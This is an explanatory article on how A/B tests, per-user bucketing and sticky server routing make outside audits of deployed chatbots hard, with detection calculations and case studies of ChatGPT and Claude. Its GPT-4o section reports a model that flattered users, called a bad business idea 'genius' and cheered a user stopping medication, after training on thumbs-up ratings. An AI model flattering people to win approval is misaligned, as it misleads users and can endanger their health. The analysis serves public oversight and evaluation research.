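# How A/B testing and per-user bucketing hinder outside monitoring of deployed AI behavior

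## How two users of the same AI product get different behavior

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives users different versions of a product and compares the results. Search engines, online shops and social networks have long run such tests, and AI chatbot companies now run them too. Two people who type the same question into the same chatbot on the same day may therefore get answers from different models, or from one model under different hidden instructions, usually with nothing on the screen to indicate this.

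When users get different versions of an AI system, outsiders have trouble establishing how it behaves. Journalists, academic researchers and regulators mostly rely on black-box audits, in which they send inputs and record outputs without seeing the system's inner workings. They record the behavior of whichever version their test account gets. Suppose one user in fifty gets a version of a chatbot that gives dangerous advice about drug doses. A reporter who hears of it, opens an account and asks about doses will most likely get a sound answer, and may well drop the story.

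Engineers call each version in an A/B test an arm, and they call sorting users into groups bucketing. A staged rollout uses the same method for a different purpose. The company intends to release a change, and gives it to a growing share of users instead of everyone at once.

### The path of one message

A chat product, the app or website that ordinary users talk to, contains much more than a language model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from question to answer into nine layers, and a provider can run different versions at nearly all of them.

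When a user submits a question, the product looks up the account's subscription, A/B bucket and feature flags (software switches that turn a function on for some users and off for others). It gathers the user's custom instructions, earlier messages and anything it has stored in memory. The provider places a system prompt before all this, containing instructions that the user usually never sees. The provider also sets how randomly the model picks its words and how long it may reason before answering.

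Routing automatically chooses which model or server answers a request. The request then passes through schedulers and caches to a particular set of weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The model may use tools such as web search. The product then formats the answer for the screen, and a filter may still alter or block it.

Outside researchers can control some of these differences. Wang and colleagues sent the same test questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the chat products and the API, the programming interface that developers and most researchers use. They typed plain text only, switched off memory and chat history, disabled tools where they could, and tried publicly circulating copies of the system prompts. They could not see the A/B bucket, the servers or the exact model weights. A model's name does not always show which version is running either. One identifier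 they requested through the API ended in a date, which suggests a fixed version, but another ended in "latest", which suggests that the provider can change the model at any time.

### Hashing and bucketing

A large technology company may run hundreds or thousands of A/B tests at once. *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (Li, Jamkhande and colleagues, 2022) explains that assignment must therefore be fast, that a user's version in one test must not depend on their version in another, and that returning users must get the same version. Companies can meet these requirements by calculating each user's assignment instead of looking it up in a list. *How Evaluation Works*, from the documentation of the commercial testing platform Statsig, describes the steps.

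1. The platform generates a salt, a string of its own for each experiment or rollout rule.
2. It joins the salt to the user's ID and puts the pair through a hash function, which turns any text into a very large number. The number looks random, but the same text always produces the same one.
3. It divides that number by 10,000 and keeps the remainder. This is the user's bucket, from 0 to 9,999.
4. It checks which arm owns that bucket.

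If a provider gives a new system prompt to the 2% of users in buckets 0 to 199, a user in bucket 137 gets it today, tomorrow and on another phone, while a user in bucket 350 does not. When the provider raises the share to 5%, the threshold moves to 500 and both users get the prompt. Datadog's *Traffic splitting* describes the same behavior for a rollout that grows from 30% to 50%. According to Statsig, a company that cuts a rollout from 50% to zero and later restores it under the same rule exposes the same half of its users again. Users therefore cannot leave an arm by asking again the next week. Platforms differ in some cases, however, and Optimizely's *How bucketing works* says that lowering and then raising the traffic of a running experiment may move some users to another version.

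Meta's advertising experiments use nearly the same method with a different hash function, and *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) describes Meta's approach as broadly in line with the rest of the industry.

Because every experiment has its own salt, a user in bucket 137 for a system prompt test may be in bucket 8,020 for a safety filter test. Ten independent tests with two equal arms each produce 1,024 equally likely combinations, so two accounts that are in the same arm of one test will rarely match in all ten.

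OpenAI announced in *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) that it was buying Statsig, an A/B testing platform that had "already played a central role" in how it shipped products. A later OpenAI job advertisement, *Engineering Manager, Core Experimentation*, names teams across ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex, subscriptions and model measurement among those that use Statsig to introduce new capabilities and to roll changes forward or back. Neither page lists the experiments running in ChatGPT.

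The hash does not always determine which arm a user gets. Before assigning an arm, Statsig checks for overrides, which manually place particular IDs in an arm, and for holdouts, which are groups of users the company keeps on the default version. A targeting rule can also exclude everyone who lacks some attribute. So a provider can place any account in any arm, including a tester's. The provider also records which users saw which arm, because it needs this information to compute the results.

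### Users, sessions, requests and rules

The ID that goes into the hash can identify a user, a business contract, or a single request or pageview. Most online experiments assign by user, according to *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021). But when a business buys software for its staff, everyone on the contract needs the same features, so the provider typically assigns everyone on it to the same version. When a provider cannot identify its visitors, it often assigns each request or pageview separately.

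According to Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker (2010), most online experiments at the time relied on a user ID stored in a cookie, a small file by which a website recognizes a browser. A cookie does not reliably identify a person. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* warns that people who clear their cookies may land in the other group on their next visit. Coey and Bailey, then data scientists at Facebook, point out that one person's several cookies can be split between the test and control groups. In a chatbot that people use without logging in, assignment by cookie can amount to assignment by session.

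Google's advertising service by default assigned people to a version afresh at every search, so one person could see both versions in a day. In 2018 it added the option to split people by cookie (Google, 2018). Assignment can also be by machine. Google Cloud describes infrastructure experiments that typically change 1% of the company's machines, so the version depends on where a request runs.

Besides assigning users at random, providers assign them by rule, based on subscription plan, country, or inferred age. A tester who knows the rule can often satisfy it by paying for the plan or testing from the right country, though an inferred age is harder because the tester may not see what the system inferred. Such steps can't get an account into a particular arm of a randomized test. Providers can also easily combine the two methods by randomly splitting users within a targeted group.

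Two users in the same arm of an A/B test can still get different answers. One cause is personalization, in which a user's history, memory or settings shape the reply. Another is sampling noise, because the model picks its words partly at random. Wang and colleagues asked every question five times and measured how often two runs were both right or both wrong. The rate was 96.9% through the API and 94.8% through the chat products. For GPT 5.4 Thinking on a set of pronoun puzzles, it was 95.9% through the API and 77.5% in ChatGPT. The chat figures may overstate sampling noise, because the researchers rotated the runs among several accounts, which may have been in different arms.

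Finally, providers keep changing their products for everyone, so a complaint from Monday and a check on Thursday may concern different systems. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by keeping all their sessions ready and submitting each question to every session within seconds.

### Why providers test on their users

Companies have good reasons to test changes on randomly chosen users. A change can pass every internal check and still turn out badly in use, and comparing results before and after a release is a weak way to find out. If complaints rise in the week after a release, the cause may be the release or the start of the school term. When users are assigned to the new version at random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must come from the change.

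The other reason is caution. According to Microsoft, including more users in a test makes a company more certain about the effect of a change, but also harms more people if the change is bad. Its answer is to try a change on staff or beta users first, then on 1% of the general population, 5%, 10% and so on, measuring the effects at every step. In one Microsoft News test, a configuration error removed the search box from the new-tab page in both test groups. Comparing the groups didn't reveal the error because both had it. The team found it by comparing them with users outside the test, and shut the experiment down.

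A faulty version released to 2% of users is hard for outsiders to find, but it also reaches one-fiftieth as many people as a full release. A blanket ban on A/B tests would therefore make products easier to audit but bad releases more harmful. Even with A/B tests, a company catches a problem only if it measures it and heeds the results, as OpenAI learned from its GPT-4o update of April 2025.

### When a reported failure does not reproduce

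Somebody posts a screenshot of an alarming answer. Somebody else tries the same prompt and gets a harmless one. There are at least five ways this can come about:

- The first person fabricated the screenshot, or cropped out the part of the conversation that provoked the answer.
- The failure was real and the provider has fixed it since.
- Chance: every user's version fails once in twenty tries, say, and the second person tried twice.
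- The first user's memory, settings or earlier messages brought the answer about.
- The two accounts are in different buckets.

Readers who fail once to reproduce a reported behavior cannot tell why from that attempt alone, and fabrication is a natural first guess. In April 2026, Anthropic's public pricing page stopped listing Claude Code, the company's coding agent, as part of the $20-a-month Pro plan. Willison (2026), who had written about a hundred posts involving the product, admits in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?* to disbelieving the first screenshots. Anthropic's head of growth, Amol Avasare, then said the company was running a test on about 2% of new signups that did not affect existing subscribers. Willison doubted this too, because everyone Willison had talked to saw the new page.

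Avasare said that Anthropic had changed the public page and the documentation by mistake, and had restored them for "the 98% of folks not part of the experiment". The Decoder's *Anthropic manager hints that Pro and Max plans are outgrown* reported that Anthropic had reversed the change. But Avasare had spoken only of the pages, and Willison ended by asking whether the test was still running out of sight. Although the test concerned what a plan includes, not what a model says, it shows how little evidence outsiders have. Without the mistake on the public page, existing subscribers and 98% of new ones would have had nothing to notice.

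### How many accounts a tester needs

The difficulty can be calculated exactly. Let *p* be the share of users in the faulty arm, and *f* the chance that a single prompt in that arm triggers the failure. A tester sends *m* prompts from each of *n* accounts.

An account in the faulty arm gets through one prompt without a failure with probability 1 − *f*, and through all *m* prompts with probability (1 − *f*)^*m*. So it shows at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*. The tester does not know which arm an account is in, and only a share *p* are in the faulty one, which brings the probability for any given account down to *p*(1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*). The chance that all *n* accounts show nothing is

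[1 − *p*(1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*)]^*n*

provided that the accounts are independent draws, that chance decides each prompt separately, and that the failure never occurs in the other arms.

With Anthropic's 2% for *p* and ten accounts, (1 − *f*)^*m* shrinks toward zero as the number of prompts grows, and the whole expression falls toward 0.98^10, or about 0.82, but never below it. Ten accounts therefore miss the failure about 82% of the time even if the tester sends a million prompts from each and the faulty version fails at every prompt. Extra prompts help only if at least one account is in the faulty arm, and they don't change the chance of that.

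For a 95% chance of seeing the change at least once, 0.98^*n* must fall below 0.05, which takes 149 accounts, again with unlimited prompts. At the stages of Microsoft's rollout, it takes 299 accounts when 1% of users have the change, 59 at 5% and 29 at 10% (roughly three divided by the fraction of users who have it). A bad release is therefore hardest to detect from outside in its first days, when the provider is also least sure of it.

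When a provider assigns buckets by user, Kohavi and colleagues treat users as the statistically independent units. By that count, ten thousand prompts from ten accounts are only ten independent samples of the bucket assignments.

If the provider assigns arms by request instead of by user, it draws a new arm for each prompt. Every prompt then has a chance of *p* × *f* of producing the failure, no matter who sends it, and the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *pf*)^(*nm*). For a given *p* and *f*, only the total number of prompts, *nm*, matters. The table assumes a tester who can send 1,000 prompts, a faulty arm that receives 2% of users or requests, and a failure rate of one in ten prompts in that arm.

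| How the tester spreads 1,000 prompts | Chance of seeing nothing, assignment by user | Chance of seeing nothing, assignment by request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 account, 1,000 prompts | 98% | 14% |
| 10 accounts, 100 prompts each | 82% | 14% |
| 100 accounts, 10 prompts each | 27% | 14% |
| 1,000 accounts, 1 prompt each | 14% | 14% |

With assignment by request, sending about 1,500 prompts from a single account reduces the chance of missing the failure to 5%. Users would also notice whether assignment was by request or by user, although the failure rate over all prompts is 0.2% in both cases. With assignment by request, everyone sees the failure occasionally and it looks like bad luck. With assignment by user, one person in fifty sees it in about one prompt in ten and the rest never see it, so two honest users can contradict each other about the same product.

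Assignment by session falls in between. Here *n* counts sessions, so one tester who clears the cookies 149 times is equivalent to 149 accounts. If the provider assigns by account, clearing cookies leaves *n* at 1. Testers seldom know which method the provider uses. Eligibility rules can make detection harder still, because they set *p* to zero for some accounts. Anthropic's test covered new signups, so a newsroom with a thousand existing subscriptions would have had no chance of being included.

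Wang and colleagues put 200 questions about social stereotypes to chat products from three accounts per provider, repeated this three times, and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between accounts. They rightly warn that this does not rule out A/B tests. If 2% of users had been in a different arm, there would have been a 94% chance that none of the three accounts was in it. Even with a half-and-half split, three accounts end up in the same arm one time in four. For their main measurements of ChatGPT, they used five Enterprise accounts. If those belonged to one organization, and OpenAI assigned arms by organization, all five would have been in the same arm and would have been no more useful than one account for detecting a difference between arms.

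## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI tested a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on a small number of users. They seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it to everyone. Three days later the company began withdrawing it because it praised and agreed with people almost regardless of what they told it. AI researchers call this sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who judge them to make their answers look better without being better.

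### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". The April 25 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions memory, problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds" meant to make the model more proactive.

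Users spent the weekend posting examples. Willison (2025) highlighted a Reddit post from a user whose proposal to sell excrement on a stick ChatGPT had called "genius". When another user announced a plan to stop taking medication, the reply began "I am so proud of you", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025). Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) reports that ChatGPT appeared to reassure a third user, who claimed to have saved a toaster instead of three cows and two cats.

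On Sunday, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce this behavior. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the earlier version before paying users did, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

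So for part of that time, people on different plans were using different models, and anyone who checked the weekend's screenshots on Monday may have been testing a model with new instructions. BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated* describes a reporter who had barely used ChatGPT over the weekend, asked GPT-4o about its sycophancy after Altman's Sunday post, and got a denial. Asking a model to describe itself is a poor test, and OpenAI had probably changed the instructions by then.

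OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29), blamed a focus on short-term feedback. The second, on May 2, described how the company had trained, tested and approved the model.

### How the model passed its tests

OpenAI tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one candidate model. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes answers and learns to produce more of the kind that score highly. Several reward signals determine the score. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

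OpenAI then ran several checks on the candidate. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test sets, generally looked good. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users. Some expert testers who talked to the model reported that it "felt" slightly off. In the A/B test, OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the users' approval and decided to launch, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

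The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) supplied details that OpenAI had left out, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had created many versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them to the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these on some users. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of the standout version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

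Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, unless the discussion took place outside the formal tests.

### What the A/B test could measure

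Random assignment allowed OpenAI to conclude that HH had caused the better numbers, but not that HH was a better model. Suppose a user's approval of an answer is the sum of how useful the answer is (*u*) and how pleasant its flattery is (*s*). An A/B test compares average approval in the two arms, so it measures the change in *u* plus the change in *s*. A model that loses one point of usefulness and gains three points of flattery scores two points higher. Adding users makes the estimate of the sum more precise but doesn't separate the two changes.

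Another weakness of the thumbs data was that OpenAI used the same kind of signal to train the model and to judge it. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will tend to get them in the test too, whether its answers are better or just more flattering. The buttons also collect very little information, and a user can't use them to report that an answer was pleasant but wrong. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) drew on a survey of ChatGPT users and concluded that its feedback features encourage simple, frequent comments on performance.

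Usage patterns have a similar problem, since people may return to a chatbot because it helps them or because it flatters them. The essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that companies that release only the updates that raise retention will gradually select for models that hold on to users. But it concedes that a yes-or-no decision on each update is a weak form of selection. HH fits that concession, because its flattery came mainly from training and the A/B test failed to catch it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams examined HH and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The test may still have made the flattery somewhat worse, because OpenAI was choosing among several candidates and the most flattering one would win if they were otherwise equal.

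Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. After August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a hypothetical arm of 100,000 users, that is about 70 people. If the new version harmed all of them so badly that they quit, the share of users returning would fall by only 0.07 percentage points, and a slight gain among everyone else would offset the drop. But some of the people in the Times's cases came back daily, for hours at a time, so they would have counted as successes.

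Critics disagreed about how far to rely on hands-on testers. Mowshowitz (2025), in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, would let them block a launch until someone changes their minds. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, thinks people may notice subtle shifts that benchmarks miss, but doubts that their judgments are stable or indicate much about how risky an update is. The testers were right about HH, but one case can't show how often they would raise false alarms, and OpenAI has not published their record on other updates.

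### What users in the test arm could have known

Some users received HH before April 24. Those who saw two answers side by side knew they were taking part in a test. The OpenAI forum post *Give users an option to opt out of response selection* quotes the notice that came with such comparisons: "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT." The notice doesn't include a version name, so the user couldn't tell a reporter which version it was. OpenAI gave other users HH without a comparison while recording their ratings and visits, and its two explanations don't mention any notice to them.

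OpenAI described the size of the test only as "a small number of our users". It gave no dates and did not say how many versions it had compared, which plans or countries it had included, or how big the difference in ratings was. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so a test group of 0.1% of them would have included half a million people. A journalist would have had to open about 3,000 new accounts for a 95% chance of getting at least one into that group.

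Al-Sibai's *Sam Altman Admits That New OpenAI Updates Made ChatGPT’s Personality Insufferable* refers to weeks of complaints before the release. Altman and other OpenAI leaders had been getting strange emails since March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. But the version that OpenAI had given everyone in late March, known internally as GG, was sycophantic too. Someone who complained of flattery in mid-April might have been in the HH arm or using the same GG as everyone else. A version label on each answer would have shown which, but a friend's milder answer to the same prompt would not have, because GG's own answers varied.

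Even afterwards, outsiders disagreed about which version OpenAI had restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that it was the GPT-4o of November 2024, whereas Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was GG. Reports about the API also conflicted. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) told developers that they could not yet get the update there, while The Decoder wrote that the API name "chatgpt-4o-latest" still pointed to the newest ChatGPT model. A researcher measuring the flattery through the API during those few days could not have been sure of testing the right model.

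### Why everyone noticed after the release

After the full release, every user had the faulty version, so a single account was enough to find it. Anyone who doubted a screenshot could try the prompt themselves, and people could compare the new ChatGPT with the one they had used the week before.

It probably also mattered that the A/B test collected reactions only from the people being flattered. A stranger reading an exchange on Reddit can see that the praise is excessive more easily than the person whose business plan has just been called genius. This may be why the testers liked HH while OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy* observed that many users seemed to like the behavior even after the release, so the A/B test may well have accurately measured what the average user preferred.

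Full release did not expose all the flattery, however. GG had reached all users in March, and its milder flattery lasted a month before a sudden jump brought a public outcry within a weekend. Altman's complaint about "the last couple" of updates covered GG too, but OpenAI made it the default again to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### OpenAI's promises and its release notes

OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update proactively and that its release notes had not been detailed enough. It promised to announce changes to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not" and to explain their known limitations. It also said that concerns about behavior could block a launch "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". In some cases, volunteers would try a model first in an "alpha" phase. OpenAI would also give more weight to hands-on testing before any users got a model,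 which would protect people in test arms too. It did not promise to publish the size, dates or arms of its A/B tests.

OpenAI has only partly kept the promise about announcements. Its model notes record some small changes, such as new instructions about image generation in May 2025 and a system prompt that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January 2026. But on June 6, 2025, five weeks after the promise, OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini deployed less than a week earlier, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. The notes have no entry for that deployment. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons before answering, and by mistake also cut the setting meant for longer reasoning. The notes first mention this on February 4, in an entry that attributes such adjustments to "ongoing experiments" without describing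 the experiments.

The notes list known limitations for a voice update and a new reasoning model in June 2025, but not for the tone changes in February, March and May 2026, the kind of change that went wrong with GPT-4o.

OpenAI also announces changes in several places, and a researcher who relied only on its model notes would miss three changes. The first came after GPT-5's release in August 2025, when OpenAI made the model's tone warmer and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to a notice quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*. If so, OpenAI had begun to measure what it failed to measure in April. The second was the May 2026 switch to a new default model, which Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) covered. The third was an update that OpenAI announced in August 2026 in its blog post *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026).

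Outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's promise to block bad launches, because a canceled launch may leave no public trace. The notes up to August 2026 mention no alpha phase.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 to reduce "overly flattering language", according to the copy of its model notes in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The update applied to people on the Free and Go plans and those not signed in, while the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers did not change. OpenAI's separate product notes, *ChatGPT release notes*, do not list the update among that day's changes. Outsiders could still use the model notes entry to choose which accounts to compare, one free and one paid. No entry in the model notes for 2025 or 2026 gives comparable information about an A/B test.

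## Contradictory complaints about Claude in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's flattering update was easy to find once every ChatGPT user had it. Changes in the behavior of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, were harder to find. In three episodes between August 2025 and April 2026, some users ran into worse or different behavior while others noticed nothing. Server bugs caused the first episode and an A/B test caused the second. The third had several causes, which users argued about for weeks before Anthropic published an explanation.

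### Three server bugs at once

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and offers it through its own products and API and through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. In early August 2025, some customers began to complain of worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August and found three overlapping bugs.

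The first was a routing error. Anthropic had set up some servers for a coming version of its Sonnet 4 model that could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. From August 5, Anthropic sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to these servers, which made the answers worse. On August 29, a routine change to how it spread work among servers unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

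About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004%, or one in 250,000, on Vertex AI. If requests were misrouted independently of one another, a researcher testing through Vertex AI would have needed at least 750,000 requests for a 95% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. That researcher could have reported in good faith that Sonnet 4 was working normally during the hour when 16% of its requests were misrouted.

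The second bug came from a configuration mistake made on August 25 on servers with Google chips behind Anthropic's own API. The model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Its answer to a question in English might contain a Thai word, and code it wrote might contain obvious syntax errors. The bug lasted until August 28 in Opus 4 and 4.1 and until September 2 in Sonnet 4. It did not affect customers of Bedrock or Vertex AI.

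The third bug was the most erratic. Before a model picks its next word, the software narrows the choice to the most probable candidates. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method for this, which sometimes returned completely wrong results on Google's chips. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault, but Anthropic removed it in late August because its engineers believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Whether the fault appeared depended on how many requests the chips were processing together, what other operations ran before and after, and even whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

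Anthropic confirmed this third bug in Haiku 3.5 and saw user reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4, but withdrew the change there as a precaution. Even with full access to its own servers and code, Anthropic could not establish whether Sonnet 4 had been faulty, so an outsider with a handful of test accounts could not have done so either.

### How sticky routing concentrated the trouble

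Anthropic describes its routing as "sticky", meaning that once the wrong kind of server had answered a message, the same server was likely to get the follow-ups too. Providers often have a good reason to route this way, since a server that has already processed a conversation can continue it with less computation.

A simple model shows what stickiness does to users. Let *q* be the chance that the first message of a conversation goes to a wrong server. Each later message stays with the previous kind of server with probability *s*, and otherwise gets a fresh draw. The chance that any given message goes to a wrong server is then *sq* + (1 − *s*)*q*, which is just *q*. Stickiness leaves the overall share of bad requests unchanged. But a conversation that starts on a right server now moves to a wrong one with a probability of only (1 − *s*)*q* per message, so the chance that a conversation of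 *k* messages never touches a wrong server rises to

(1 − *q*)(1 − (1 − *s*)*q*)^(*k* − 1)

Anthropic has not published the value of *s*. The table assumes 50-message conversations and compares no stickiness (*s* = 0) with strong stickiness (*s* = 0.95).

| Share of requests going to wrong servers | Stickiness | Conversations with any bad message | Average number of bad messages in those conversations |
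| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8% | none | 33% | 1.2 |
| 0.8% | strong | 2.7% | 15 |
| 16% | none | nearly 100% | 8 |
| 16% | strong | 43% | 18 |

Without stickiness, a third of these conversations in the early weeks would have contained an odd answer or two, which people would probably have ignored. With strong stickiness, 97% would have had no trouble, and a bad server would have handled about 15 of the 50 messages in each of the rest. A provider that tracks only the average over all requests would see 0.8% affected in both cases. In the worst hour, stickiness would have left more than half of the conversations unaffected. This fits Anthropic's description of the period after August 29, when many more users had problems while others saw normal performance, "creating confusing and contradictory reports".

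Sticky routing can feel to a user like being in a bad arm of an A/B test. A person in a test normally stays in the same arm on every visit, whereas a new conversation may be routed afresh. Anthropic did not explain how long its stickiness lasted. If a new conversation did reset the routing, someone who took the usual advice to start one would probably have got better answers, and might have concluded that their own earlier prompts were at fault.

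Anthropic's standard evaluations did not detect the problems users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit when engineers can read conversations that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the failures. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two. It has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that users reach. This should especially help catch routing errors, which a test on a correctly configured server can't find.

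### An A/B test in Claude Code's plan mode

Claude Code has a plan mode, in which the agent proposes a plan and the user approves or rejects it before the agent changes any code. In March 2026, a developer building a tool to display these plans found an A/B test inside the program and described it on the blog backnotprop. The developer later removed some of the details, but *Anthropic Is Silently A/B Testing Claude Code's Plan Mode on Paying Users*, an article on aiproductivity, had already repeated them.

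The test had a control arm, whose users got the normal instructions, and three others that Anthropic called "trim", "cut" and "cap", each stricter than the last about plan length. The cap arm's instructions limited a plan to 40 lines and forbade prose paragraphs and sections on context and background. If a plan went over the limit, Claude had to "delete prose, not file paths". When a user left plan mode, the program recorded the plan's length, whether the user had approved it, and the user's arm.

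A leaked copy of the program's source code, posted online as *source dump of claude code*, contains an engineer's notes on the purpose of the test. The main measure was the average cost per session. Output from Claude's Opus model costs five times as much as input, so shorter plans might save money. But the engineer warned that costs could rise in the test group whose plans were capped in length if Claude wrote a plan, counted the lines and then rewrote it. Anthropic would therefore also track the rates of bad feedback and tool failures, and the number of requests per session.

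The notes also include a baseline. Over the two weeks to March 2, the median plan had 4,906 characters, and users rejected about 20% of plans shorter than 2,000 characters but 50% of those longer than 20,000. Users may dislike long plans, but hard tasks also need longer plans and probably go wrong more often, whatever the plan's length. Separating these two explanations takes a randomized test, so Anthropic had a decent reason to run one.

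The Anthropic engineer responsible for the test explained it in the Hacker News discussion of the blog post. Shorter plans were meant to keep users from hitting their usage limits so often. A few thousand users had been in the cap arm. Early results showed little effect on how often users hit the limits, and the engineer ended the test.

This test was discovered because Claude Code runs on the user's own computer, so the names of the arms were in a file that a determined user could take apart. People who use a chatbot in a web browser usually have no such file. Even for Claude Code, the method depends on luck, because the program falls back on the normal instructions if it hasn't received an arm from Anthropic's server. A careful tester who blocks the program's background connections might therefore never leave the control arm. Anthropic's own staff used a different plan mode, which interviews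 the user. The engineer's notes describe them as a reference group outside the test, so they would not have noticed an overly terse plan in their daily work.

Besides the random test, the same file shows a rule that assigned users by subscription. Subscribers to the most expensive individual tier and business customers on Team and Enterprise contracts got three planning agents by default, and everyone else got one. Two users in the control arm could therefore have received different plans for the same task because one of them paid more.

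### Whether Anthropic should have told users

The aiproductivity article argues that developers use the plan to check what an AI agent intends to do, so a company should not quietly make it less detailed. Users were not told about the test and could not opt out. Two developers on the same team could have received plans of different quality without knowing why. The article favors a setting for plan length, since some people like short plans and others want every detail before they let an agent change their code.

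Anthropic's *Data usage* page for Claude Code explains what usage data the program collects and how to turn collection off, but it doesn't mention experiments. A user could read the whole page without suspecting that a colleague's copy of Claude Code was working under different instructions.

There is a reasonable case for the engineer too. Anthropic changes Claude Code's instructions for all users whenever it likes, so it would be strange to require consent only when it tries a change on a few thousand people. Users who know they are in a test of shorter plans may also judge plans differently, which would spoil the result. The test ended once the early results were disappointing.

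These arguments justify keeping the hypothesis secret during a test, but not hiding that the test exists or which arm a user is in. Claude Code could display the arm's code name without explaining it, and users could then quote it in complaints.

The worry about oversight seems stronger than the complaint about paying $200 a month for a changing product. A developer who gets a 40-line plan with no background may approve it faster simply because there is less to object to. None of the measures in the engineer's notes would show directly whether users still understood what they were approving. OpenAI had made a similar mistake with GPT-4o, when it counted users' approval without accounting for what they were approving of.

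### Three product changes in spring 2026

By March, users were also complaining that Claude Code had become careless and forgetful. Fortune (2026) reported on April 14 that many developers found it worse at following instructions and at complex work. On April 23, Anthropic traced the problems to three changes in another postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Change in Claude Code | In effect in 2026 | Who got it |
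| --- | --- | --- |
| Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Users of the same models who resumed a session after more than an hour |
| A new instruction told Claude to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

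Reasoning effort determines how long the model works through a problem before it acts. At the high setting, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and "slightly" less intelligent, so the company made medium the default. It announced the change in a dialog box inside the program, and a spokesperson told critics that the public changelog listed it. Most users left the setting at medium, and some had evidently not taken in the announcement. One programmer wrote on Hacker News that they learned about the new default only after the quality of the output "nosedived" and they had lost perhaps a day's work.

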